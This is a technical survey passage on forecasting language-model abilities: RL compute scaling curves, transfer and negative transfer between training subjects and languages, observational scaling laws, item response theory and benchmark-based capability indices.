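A forecast based on pretraining compute does not include the effect of RL. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rate R during RL:

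R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. They measured compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one processor working for one hour. They accurately predicted an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate at 100,000 GPU-hours from its first 50,000 GPU-hours of training. For a larger model, they used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict the success rate at 45,000.

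The fits excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and the models were tested on held-out problems from the mathematics collection used for training. The estimated performance ceiling depended on the training method, so a forecast for one method can't be carried over to another. Using higher numerical precision in one layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and some methods that looked better early in training had lower ceilings.

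Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on other kinds of task. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis to each copy's first 200 training steps. Both fitted closely and were often nearly indistinguishable. The researchers then continued training to step 350, bringing total compute to almost twice that used in the fit.

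The scores of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The other model's scores began to level off, so the straight line overestimated them by a growing amount. The first 200 steps had given little basis for choosing between the curves. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tasks, but much less reliable for coding and planning.

Both studies predicted the later part of a training run from its beginning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) instead predicted the results of separate, larger runs, which used up to about 100 times as much compute, for systems that learned to play two video games. Elo ratings, which rank players by comparing them with each other, were much more predictable than average game scores. These systems were not language models, and each was trained and tested on a single game.

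### Extrapolation ranges and the gap between models

Forecasters have predicted loss over much larger increases in compute than they have most task scores. They have also predicted loss in other fields. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of particle-physics data and predicted the loss of five larger models, which used up to 113 times the compute, to within 1%. The table compares the increases in compute in these tests with those a forecaster might have to cover.

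| Forecast or gap | Quantity | Factor of compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4's loss on code | At least 10,000 | Accurate |
| OpenAI | Success on selected coding problems | At least 1,000 | Accurate except on the easiest group |
| *Predict before you train* | Loss on particle-physics data | Up to 113 | Within 1% |
| *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* | Performance in two video games | Up to about 100 | Accurate |
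| *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* | Loss and overall benchmark score | 8 | On the predicted curves |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Twelve benchmark scores | Up to 6.7 | Average error of 2 points |
| Snell and colleagues | Loss at which scores leave chance | 1.9 to 4.3 | Within 0.1 |
| Khatri and colleagues | Mathematics during RL | 2 and 2.8 | Accurate |
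| Hu and colleagues | Low success rates on three tasks | About 2.6 | Off by up to a fifth of the true rate |
| Cheng and colleagues | Several kinds of task during RL | Almost 2 | Good for mathematics, unreliable for coding and planning |
| Gap: GPT-3 to PaLM | Pretraining compute | 8 | |
| Gap: OpenAI's o1 to o3 | RL compute | More than 10 | |
| Gap: one year of frontier growth | Training compute | About 5 | |
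| Gap: two years of frontier growth | Training compute | About 25 | |

The figure for Hu and colleagues assumes that compute rises with the square of model size, because they trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its number of parameters. Khatri and colleagues report the gap between o1 and o3, and a similar one between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4.

Most of the tests on language tasks forecast across a two- to eightfold increase in compute, which is about one year's growth in training compute but less than two years' growth. The RL tests on language models cover a much smaller increase than the one from o1 to o3. OpenAI's coding forecast covers a much larger range, but only for problems that small models could sometimes solve.

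A method with a short range in the table may still work beyond it. Krajewski and colleagues had no larger models to test, and when they fitted the curve to less compute, the errors stayed fairly low on most benchmarks. Snell and colleagues did reach a limit, because their predictions failed when they used weaker models. The largest run by Krajewski and colleagues used only about an eighth of GPT-3's compute, so frontier developers would be using the method far above the scale at which it was tested.

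### Abilities that leave no trace in small models

None of these methods has forecast an ability that smaller models showed no trace of. OpenAI needed every model to solve every problem at least once, and Krajewski and colleagues needed scores clearly above guessing. Hu and colleagues could detect far weaker abilities, but a model that fails 100,000 times in a row may have a success rate of 1 in a million or of zero, and those two rates would lead to very different forecasts for larger models.

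The two-stage route does not fully avoid this problem. The loss can improve while accuracy is flat, but nobody knows what loss corresponds to success until some model has risen above chance. The same is true of the loss threshold that Du and colleagues found. A forecaster could borrow the curve from a similar task, or use observational scaling laws, which infer a model's general ability from its scores on many benchmarks. Both methods assume that the new task will behave like the old ones.

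Snell and colleagues come closest to forecasting an ability before it appears, since their starting models scored no better than chance with ordinary prompting. But fine-tuning still had to produce some success in those models, so the ability was hidden rather than absent. If no amount of fine-tuning raises the score, the method can't predict when the ability will appear.

Forecasters can sometimes find early signs of an ability by comparing several training runs or examining a model's internals. Baherwani and colleagues found model sizes at which some seeds learned an ability and others never did, so several runs may reveal an ability that doesn't appear in a single run. The forecasts in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* relied on a known internal precursor. To forecast a new ability this way, researchers would have to identify its precursor before any model had the ability.

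## How learning one task changes performance on another

Most of the forecasts described so far predict a model's score on a task from other models' results on the same task. They can fail when a model gets better or worse at a task because of what it learned on a different one. Researchers measure this transfer by training a model on one subject and testing it on others. The effects are often large and hard to predict for a particular model, and they change when the training and test subjects are swapped.

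### How transfer defeats a single-task forecast

Suppose a task needs two skills. A model applies the first correctly 90% of the time and the second 30% of the time. If the skills succeed or fail independently, the model completes the task 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the time. The developer then trains the model on a different task that also needs the second skill, and its success rate on that skill rises to 90%. The model now completes the original task 81% of the time, although nobody trained it on that task.

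The task's earlier scores would have given no sign of this. If three successive models had applied the first skill 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and the second 30% of the time, they would have scored 21%, 24% and 27%, a trend that suggests about 30% for the next model. A finer metric or a longer test would not have changed the forecast. Even a forecaster who had tested the skills separately would have needed to know what the developer was about to train on and whether the training would carry over.

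The same improvement in a skill can raise performance much more on one task than on another. If a task requires two skills that succeed independently, the model's success rate on the task is the product of the two skills' success rates. When the first skill succeeds 90% of the time, raising the second from 30% to 90% takes the model from 27% to 81%, a gain of 54 points. When the first succeeds only 10% of the time, the same improvement takes the model from 3% to 9%, a gain of 6 points. Training can also weaken one skill while strengthening another. If the first skill had fallen from 90% to 50% as the second rose to 90%, the model would have reached 45% instead of 81%.

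### What tasks share inside a model

Two tasks may depend on the same representation, which is a pattern of internal activity that encodes something such as a date or a quantity. According to *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Barnett, 2024), theorists generally explain transfer by saying that a model that already has a useful representation needs fewer examples to learn a new task that relies on it. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026), researchers removed part of the internal activity that models used for one kind of problem and substituted the corresponding part from another kind. The substitution generally restored some of the performance lost through the removal. But in Llama models, moving activity from problems about hours to problems about months improved performance, while moving it the other way made performance worse than in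 the unaltered models.

Tasks can also share methods, such as writing out steps or running a program instead of calculating unaided. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, used RL to train models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family to write and run short programs while solving maths problems. On three tests covering several subjects, the standard 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.7% without the programming tool and 38.7% with it. A model of the same size that had learned to use the tool on maths alone averaged 53.2%. It also used the tool on questions about physics, biology, business and philosophy. Some of the gain may come from learning how to call the tool and present an answer, because giving the standard model the tool lowered its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 51.9% to 18.0%.

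For a very small amount of training, the effect on another task follows from a short formula. The gradient of a task's error gives the direction in which changing the parameters would increase that error fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. If g₁ is the gradient for the task in training, g₂ the gradient for another task and η the size of the step, then

change in error on the other task ≈ −η (g₁ · g₂)

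The product g₁ · g₂ is positive when the two tasks require similar changes to the parameters, so that training on one also reduces the error on the other, and negative when they require opposing changes. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a version of this measure to choose which of six subjects to train on next. In two small models, the average score over 14 tests was up to 2.8 points higher than with a method based only on how fast the model was learning each subject.

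According to the formula, steps of the same size on either task should help the other equally. Measured transfer is far from symmetrical, so the asymmetry must come from what happens over many steps or from how a change in error turns into a change in score. A forecaster therefore can't predict the result of a long training run from gradients measured at its start.

### Transfer measured by loss

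The earliest scaling studies made transfer look orderly. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some models only on Python code and others on English text first and then on Python. They worked out how much extra Python a model of the first kind would have needed to match the loss of the second, and called this the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, it followed

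D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, N is the number of parameters, and k, α and β are fitted constants. For transfer from English to Python, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

In one case, a model with 40 million parameters, trained on English and then fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, did as well as if it had trained only on Python, with roughly 1,000 times as much of it. By the formula, a model ten times as large gets 2.4 times as much effective data from its English training, about the same benefit as fine-tuning on 100 times as much Python. The relation held over a 10,000-fold range of model sizes, with no sign of a threshold. When Hernandez and colleagues replaced half the English with other programming languages, the exponent for model size did not change.

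Hernandez and colleagues also found negative transfer. When Python was plentiful, the smallest models did worse if they had trained on English first, and they didn't catch up even with far more Python than they would normally have needed. The researchers called this ossification and compared the pretrained parameters to a bad starting point. They did not test whether better training settings would have fixed the problem, and they thought large models might behave differently.

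The 2021 study covered only one target, Python. Barnett fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on five kinds of data and fitted

loss = (A p^−α + G) f^−β + E

where p is the amount of pretraining, f the amount of fine-tuning data and E the minimum achievable loss. G is the "transfer gap", the part of the obstacle to learning the new data that no amount of pretraining would remove. The exponent for pretraining stayed between 0.61 and 0.76, so extra pretraining reduced its part of the obstacle at a similar rate for all five. But G ranged from 0.17 for recent maths papers to 2.57 for biographies from an invented world, and intuition was a poor guide to it. The genome of a domestic cat had a gap of 0.55, smaller than that of a statistics textbook. Barnett's explanation is that the genome contains little structure for any model to learn.

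Forecasters can use results from some kinds of text to reduce how much they need to measure on others. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) found that combining results from several pretraining datasets can predict performance on a new one better than fitting a separate scaling law. All three studies concern loss, though, and task scores have proved much less regular.

### Training on one subject and testing on others

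Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used RL to train separate copies of Qwen2.5 on six subjects, with 3,000 examples of each. Scores in maths, code and science rose after training on other subjects. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) rose little unless the model had trained on that subject. Training on other subjects helped most on the easier maths and code tests, and considerably less on AIME, a difficult maths competition. The researchers suggest that pretraining text contains a lot of maths, code and science, so training on almost anything brings out knowledge the model already has.

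In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a 4-billion-parameter model from the later Qwen3 family, with 5,000 examples per subject. The table shows how many percentage points each score changed from the first training step to the last.

| Subject of training | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
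| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic raised the maths score almost as much as training on maths did. Training on maths raised the logic score by 9 points, compared with 77 points from training on logic.

Some experiments found broader transfer. *Reasoning Gym*, a library of more than 100 kinds of automatically generated problem, lets researchers train a model on one category and test it on another. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) used it to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on algorithmic tasks, such as carrying out a procedure step by step. The model's algebra score rose from 23.8% to 52.9%, and its geometry score rose from 0.8% to 23.2%. The geometry result is close to the worked example, because a forecaster looking only at the earlier geometry score would have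 had no reason to expect improvement soon. Other pairs of subjects hardly affected each other, and training on algebra lowered the score on abstract visual puzzles from 6.5% to 4.2%.

The pattern also changes with the model and the data. Cheng, Hao and colleagues had found that simulation scores improved little from training on other subjects, but Yang, Liu and colleagues found that training on tables raised them by 14.6 points and training on maths by 5.0. In the latter experiments, maths was among the least useful subjects to train on for improving the others, even though it had benefited most easily in the two earlier studies. A forecast based on transfer effects measured in another model could therefore be badly wrong.

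### New ability or better use of an old one

Training a model on one subject can raise its score on a test of another, even if it learned nothing that applies to the test. Experiments with random rewards show this most clearly, because the rewards carry no information about which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts that random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a Qwen2.5 model specialised in maths by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

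One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems. Other researchers think the training method amplifies ways of reasoning the model already favours, and the question is still open. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that a mismatch in prompt format probably makes the model's score before training look too low.

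Learning to give answers in a usable format may explain part of the transfer in the table above. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing should score about 25%. The models in that experiment started at 8% to 11%, which suggests that they often failed to give a usable answer. Maths training raised the score to only 19.6% and logic training to 21.5%, both below the score expected from guessing. These gains are only weak evidence that the models became better at science.

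Training on one task can reduce errors in reasoning on another, as well as errors in format. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 ordinary chat prompts, using a second model to score the quality of each reply. The trained model's score on MATH-500 rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, while a copy trained on maths problems scored 79.8%. On HumanEval, the set of programming problems, both models' scores rose from 58.5% to about 82%. Few of the original model's mistakes on MATH-500 had been in format, and most of the improvement came from fewer errors in reasoning.

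Training on maths did not improve conversation in the same way. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended conversation, the maths-trained model's win rate was 30%, against 61% for the chat-trained one. The first 1,000 chat prompts produced most of the gain in maths, while conversation kept improving with more prompts. This fits the idea that RL quickly brings out mathematical ability that the model already has, whatever subject it is trained on.

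For forecasters, it matters whether transfer brings out an existing ability or helps to build a new one. They can detect an existing ability in advance, for example by fine-tuning the model briefly, as Snell and colleagues did, or by sampling many answers. Cheng, Hao and colleagues took the second approach, counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. On AIME, their untrained 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts. On Zebra puzzles, which require a model to work out who owns what from a list of clues, the trained models solved problems that the untrained ones did not, but the trained models had practised on puzzles of that type.

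The training method may also affect how much carries over to other tasks. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model first imitated worked examples of disproving false mathematical statements, then practised with RL. It improved on four other maths benchmarks after the RL stage but not after the imitation stage. The training included no practice in those benchmarks' answer formats, so the gains are less likely to come from learning the formats.

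### When learning one task harms another

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on maths, code or puzzles. They started from both a base model, which had only been through pretraining, and an instruct model, which had also learned to follow instructions. The maths data consisted of competition problems and Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

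Maths training on competition problems raised the base model's average on puzzles from 9% to 24% but lowered its average on coding from 67% to 61%. Maths training on Countdown raised the puzzle average to 21% but lowered the coding average to 30%. The instruct model's coding average fell from 73% to 66% with competition problems, about the same drop as the base model's, but only to 71% with Countdown, a much smaller drop. The coding averages also hide opposite changes on individual tests. After training on competition problems, the base model's score rose from 70% to 82% on HumanEval but fell from 65% to 39% on MBPP.

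Learning the format probably explains part of the puzzle gain too. Training on code raised the base model's score on Zebra puzzles from 0.3% to 31%, about what the instruct model scored without further training. Maths training did not improve the instruct model's score on Zebra puzzles, but it raised its score from 10% to about 25% on knights-and-knaves puzzles, where each character either always lies or always tells the truth. Training on competition maths problems raised the base model's knights-and-knaves score by about 9 points, which matches the logic result of Yang, Wang and colleagues.

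Training on code lowered the base model's MATH-500 score from 56% to 51% but raised the instruct model's from 69% to 72%. Li and colleagues concluded from the base model's answers that the rigid structure of the code data had made its output inflexible, so the scoring program often could not find the answer. A model can therefore seem to lose an ability when only the format of its answers has changed.

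Training on harder problems can also reduce performance on other tasks. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues replaced a broad mixture of maths problems with mostly difficult ones, accuracy rose by 5.9 points on AIME, a maths test, but fell by 9.2 points on HumanEval, a coding test. The coding score dropped sharply after about 100 training steps, so a forecaster who checked only the early part of the run would have missed the decline.

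Yang, Wang and colleagues found that the order in which a model learns subjects also matters. A model trained on maths and then science scored 83% in maths and 41% in science. With the order reversed, it scored 78% and 25%. Training on science alone had given 38% in science, so learning maths afterwards undid much of the benefit, while learning maths first slightly increased it. Training on science, then maths, then logic gave only 64% in logic, although logic came last and training on it alone gave 88%. When the researchers mixed the three subjects from the start, the logic score rose to 95%, so the losses came from the training schedule rather than from any incompatibility between the subjects.

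Models that act as agents show similar reversals. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found modest gains in most unfamiliar environments. But after training in BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions in a simple grid world, 7-billion-parameter models fell from 28.6 to 10.3 on WebShop, an online shopping task. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained to negotiate prices in one simulated market improved from 0.32 to 0.50 in another. Its average change over all five other environments was close to zero, so it must have got worse at some of them.

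*Gym-V* (2026), a study of models that work with images, attributes its worst cases of negative transfer to a default strategy that works in training but fails elsewhere. Geometry problems probably taught a model to read the picture and answer immediately, while algorithmic tasks required it to simulate each step. If that explanation is right, a forecaster would need to know which strategy a task rewards as well as its subject.

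### Transfer between languages

Language provides a cleaner test, because the same problem can be written in many languages and have the same answer. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, wrote 100 templates for school maths problems in each of 15 languages and generated 20 versions of each by changing details such as names and numbers. They left out one language at a time and predicted its scores from the other 14. The predictions used model size, whether the model reasoned at length before answering, how much web text exists in the language and how much its grammar differs from English grammar.

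Predictions of an unseen language's average difficulty were accurate to within 3.2 percentage points. For a particular model's score in that language, the typical error was 6.0 points. Language features explained 92% of the differences in average difficulty but only 23% of the remaining variation in individual models' scores in each language. Apertus-70B, an open model trained on many languages, was predicted to score 75% in English but scored 23%. Several large models also did much worse in Estonian than predicted.

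Testing a model on ten templates in the new language reduced the typical error to 4.2 points. This better forecast required some direct testing of the ability, which is possible for a new language but not for an ability that no model has yet. All the predictions were for existing models, so they do not show how well the method would work for a larger one. Some of the variation again came from format. Models put their answers in the required form 94.5% of the time in German and 77.1% in Marathi.

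### Does transfer grow with scale?

Larger models generally benefit more from what they have learned elsewhere. Enevoldsen and colleagues estimate that a 32-billion-parameter model does about as well in Marathi as a 10-billion-parameter model does in English. Increasing model size narrowed the gap between languages with a lot of web text and those with little, but it did not reduce the disadvantage of languages whose grammar differs more from English. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), which tests whether facts learned in one language are available in another, also found more transfer in larger models, but the gains shrank with each increase in size.

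Learning one task also seems to do less harm to larger models' performance on others. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) tested models on questions from one subject after putting worked examples from another in the prompt. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters were erratic and often did worse, while those with 12 to 32 billion usually benefited from more examples. Learning from a prompt may differ from learning in training, but *CrossEnv* (2026) found a related difference between larger and smaller agents trained by RL. When trained on tasks of up to 14 steps, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved on tasks of up to 28 steps, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model got worse on the longer tasks late in training.

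Model size does not seem to change which subjects help which. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found nearly the same pattern at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Yin and colleagues found the same one-sided transfer between chat and maths at 4 and 8 billion. The variety of the training data may matter as much as model size. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved more on maths after training on 20,000 artificial coding problems of four types than after 25,000 real contest problems.

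### Smoother progress or many abilities at once

Broad transfer could make progress smoother. If many tasks draw on a skill that improves gradually, each of them improves before anyone trains on it directly, and new tasks start from a higher level. Sharing a skill could also make many abilities appear together. Suppose a group of tasks all need the second skill from the first example, and their success rates on the other skills they need are spread evenly between 10% and 90%. Raising the shared skill from 30% to 90% adds between 6 and 54 percentage points to each task and 30 points to the average. The tasks improve together gradually if the skill improves over several releases, but users see a jump across the whole group if it improves in one training run.

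The experiments support the second possibility more than the first, but only for groups of related tasks. Short training runs on one subject often added 20 points or more in maths or coding, while scores on logic puzzles and tasks about tables mostly did not change. None of the RL studies measured transfer across many model sizes, so there is little direct evidence that transfer smooths progress. The joint gains are also largest where models probably already had the ability, and in those cases a forecaster could have found signs of it beforehand.

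Most of this evidence comes from training open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on a few thousand examples of one subject at a time, though a few studies used models with up to 32 billion. Developers who train on many subjects together may see less interference, since Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that a mixture of all six subjects matched or beat training on each one alone. Outsiders can't repeat such experiments on frontier models, so they can only suspect transfer in cases such as the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A developer could train small copies of its own model on one subject at a time and measure what else changes. Forecasters without that access have to rely on published scores, which may rise together across tasks for reasons other than transfer.

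## Forecasting one task from scores on others

A forecaster who cannot train or inspect a developer's models can still use published test scores. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so scores from several tests can be pooled to predict the score on another. This method has predicted scores on several tasks once called emergent more accurately than predictions based on training compute. But it relies on patterns among past models, which may not hold when developers change their training methods or when a task is unlike the ones already measured.

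### Replacing compute with a scale built from scores

Training compute is a poor basis for comparing models from different developers. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected data on 77 pretrained models from 21 families. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, took 4.6 times as much compute to train as the smallest Llama 2 model but scored 31% on MMLU, compared with 44% for the Llama model. Microsoft's Phi-1.5 also scored 44%, with about a seventieth of the Llama model's compute, not counting the compute used by other models to generate some of its training text. A single scaling law based on compute would fit these models poorly, and a separate law for each family would usually be fitted to only three to five models.

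Ruan and colleagues therefore built a scale from the scores themselves. They took each model's results on eight standard benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, maths, programming and several languages, and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, then the one that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first sum accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, the second gives most weight to maths and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming.

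Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The families seem to share the same scale, but some need far more compute than others to reach the same point.

To predict a score on another task, Ruan and colleagues fitted

score ≈ σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + c)

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's positions on the three components, and the weights w and the constant c are specific to the task. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It turns −4 into 2%, −2 into 12%, 0 into 50%, 2 into 88% and 4 into 98%. A model series that improves steadily on the standard benchmarks can therefore stay near zero on the new task for a long time and then improve quickly.

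### Tasks once called emergent

The main test used four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, and predicted the scores of the other 30. For the two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter, because many models below the original limit already had nearly perfect scores. They also left GSM8K, the set of maths word problems, out of the standard benchmarks used to predict those two tasks, since it requires the same arithmetic.

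The predictions were close on all four tasks and much better than predictions based on compute. In several cases, the curve correctly predicted where scores would rise steeply, even though it was fitted only to models that scored slightly above guessing. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The formulas still predicted the scores well.

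The largest of the 30 models had used 75 times as much compute as the limit for the fit, far beyond the extrapolation range of most tests on language tasks. The two kinds of test are not comparable, however, because this method uses a large model's scores on standard benchmarks to predict how well that same model unscrambles words, so someone must already have trained and tested it. To forecast a model that does not exist yet, one would first have to extrapolate its benchmark scores from compute, within a single family, and then convert them into a predicted score on the task. An error in the first step would carry over into the second, as in the two-stage method.

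With dozens of models spread along one scale, scores on the same tasks rose in a smooth S-shaped curve. Some of the abruptness in the original charts therefore probably came from having few models in each family.

Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well models act as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. They held out the best tenth of the models on each of two agent benchmarks: GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one, and GPT-4 on the other. Predictions based on the weaker models' results were accurate on both benchmarks and relied heavily on programming scores. This is encouraging because nobody outside OpenAI knew GPT-4's compute, but there were only three predictions.

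### Item response theory

Educational testers have long needed to compare people who sat different exams. Their standard method, item response theory, assigns each test-taker a latent ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. The chance of a correct answer is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Suppose a model gets 73% of questions with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 right. Its ability must be 1, because σ(1) is 0.73. On questions of difficulty 3 with the same discrimination, which nobody has tested it on, it should get σ(−2), or 12%, right.

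The formula also shows how one test can give warning of a jump on another. In the table, each new model has one more unit of ability than the last. The easy questions have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and the hard ones have difficulty 4 and discrimination 2.

| Ability | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 88% | 2% |
| 3 | 95% | 12% |
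| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 88% |

Scores on the hard questions are almost zero for the first three models and then rise to 88%. Someone who also had the easy scores could see that ability was growing by one unit with each model, and could predict the rise from the difficulty and discrimination of the hard questions. But difficulty and discrimination have to be estimated from models' answers, and if every model has failed a question, there is no way to tell from those answers whether its difficulty is 6 or 60.

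In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) combined this theory with scaling laws. They used 6,612 saved copies of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, tested on 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. After estimating the questions' properties from some of the models, they needed only 50 questions per benchmark to estimate a new model's ability. Ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, so a forecaster can extrapolate it and then calculate the expected score on each question.

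The method found no useful trend on three of the ten benchmarks, BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues attribute this to questions that are too similar in difficulty and discrimination to distinguish between models. In a smaller experiment with 12 models, they discarded questions that the models almost never solved, because these don't help show which model is better. This is sensible for measuring existing models, but those questions are the most relevant to forecasting new abilities.

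### One index from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, applies the same formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Each model has one capability number, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI fits all these numbers together so that the formula reproduces the known scores as closely as possible. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets them by assigning values to two reference models.

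Not every model has to be tested on every benchmark, because models tested on two benchmarks show how much harder one is than the other. Suppose all slopes are 1, and model X scores 88% on an old benchmark and 12% on a new one. X's ability is then 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 4 units harder. If model Y was tested only on the new benchmark and scored 50%, its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. This puts Y 4 units above the old benchmark's difficulty, so it should score 98% there. In practice, many models are tested on both benchmarks in each pair, which also makes it possible to estimate the slopes.

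Chains of such links let a forecaster follow progress over years in which models outgrew one benchmark after another. They also let a forecaster fill in missing scores, but only by assuming that a single number describes each model well enough. A model that is excellent at programming and mediocre at everything else gets an intermediate capability estimate, so the index predicts too low a score in programming and too high a score elsewhere.

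### How far an estimate carries

Forecasting one test from another is easiest when both are designed to measure the same thing. Truong and colleagues estimated each model's ability separately on ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of school science questions that differ mainly in difficulty, and the two estimates had a correlation of 0.99. For the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a maths competition, the correlation was 0.80. Predicting one ability from the other therefore has a typical error of about 14% of the spread between models for ARC and 60% for AIME. The AIME correlation comes from just 12 models and may partly reflect noise. The ARC correlation comes from small models that differed enormously in size, which tends to push correlations up.

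Once the best models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, their scores no longer distinguish them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether the transcripts, the full records of how models reached their correct answers, could still distinguish them. A language model read pairs of transcripts and judged which came from the more capable model. Comparing each new model in this way with seven or eight earlier ones of known ability gave an estimate of its ability on harder questions. The average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that every new model was as able as the average earlier one.

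The researchers then used transcripts from one subject to predict ability in another. Transcripts of coding and cybersecurity tasks, in which models work with tools over many steps, predicted ability in maths and science about as well as maths and science transcripts did. But maths and science transcripts predicted coding ability poorly, with squared errors of 2.52 and 1.59 respectively, compared with 0.14 for coding transcripts and 2.14 for always predicting the average. This is possibly because long tasks with tools show how well a model reasons, plans and recovers from mistakes, while a maths solution shows mostly reasoning. Forecasters who want to know how well models will work as agents should not rely on exam results alone.

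*SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single ability with 100 named skills. A language model listed the skills required by each of 9,523 questions, the researchers merged similar skills, and a neural network estimated how well each of 3,811 models had mastered each skill. On new questions from the same five benchmarks, the models' predicted overall scores correlated at 0.989 with their actual scores.

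Arda and colleagues made the test harder by withholding two whole benchmarks from training: MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit. On the two together, the system could not predict better than chance which answers would be correct. They also let the system choose a model for each question. The table shows how often the chosen model was right, with the last column based on a smaller set of questions.

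| Benchmark | Model picked at random | Best single model in training | SkillEval, benchmark withheld | SkillEval, benchmark included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 41.5% | 46.7% | 47.0% | 54.4% |
| IFEval | 43.7% | 73.1% | 41.0% | 82.0% |

The skill estimates carried over to MuSR, which requires reasoning similar to that in one of the training benchmarks, but only well enough to match the simple rule of always using the best model. On IFEval, the system did worse than a random choice. Of the 62 skills that IFEval requires, 14 had no training questions. Arda and colleagues point out that this can't be the whole explanation, since only 23% of IFEval's questions involved any of those 14. The simple rule scored 73% on IFEval, far better than the system, so a model's general strength was a better guide to this unfamiliar benchmark than a detailed profile of its skills.

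### Is there one general ability?

Psychologists have known for more than a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They call what the tests have in common the general factor. Language models show the same pattern. Besides their own figure of nearly 80%, Ruan and colleagues cite work by Ilić in which one factor explained 85% of the variation in scores on two public leaderboards, and a study by Burnell and colleagues in which it took three factors to explain 82% on another benchmark.

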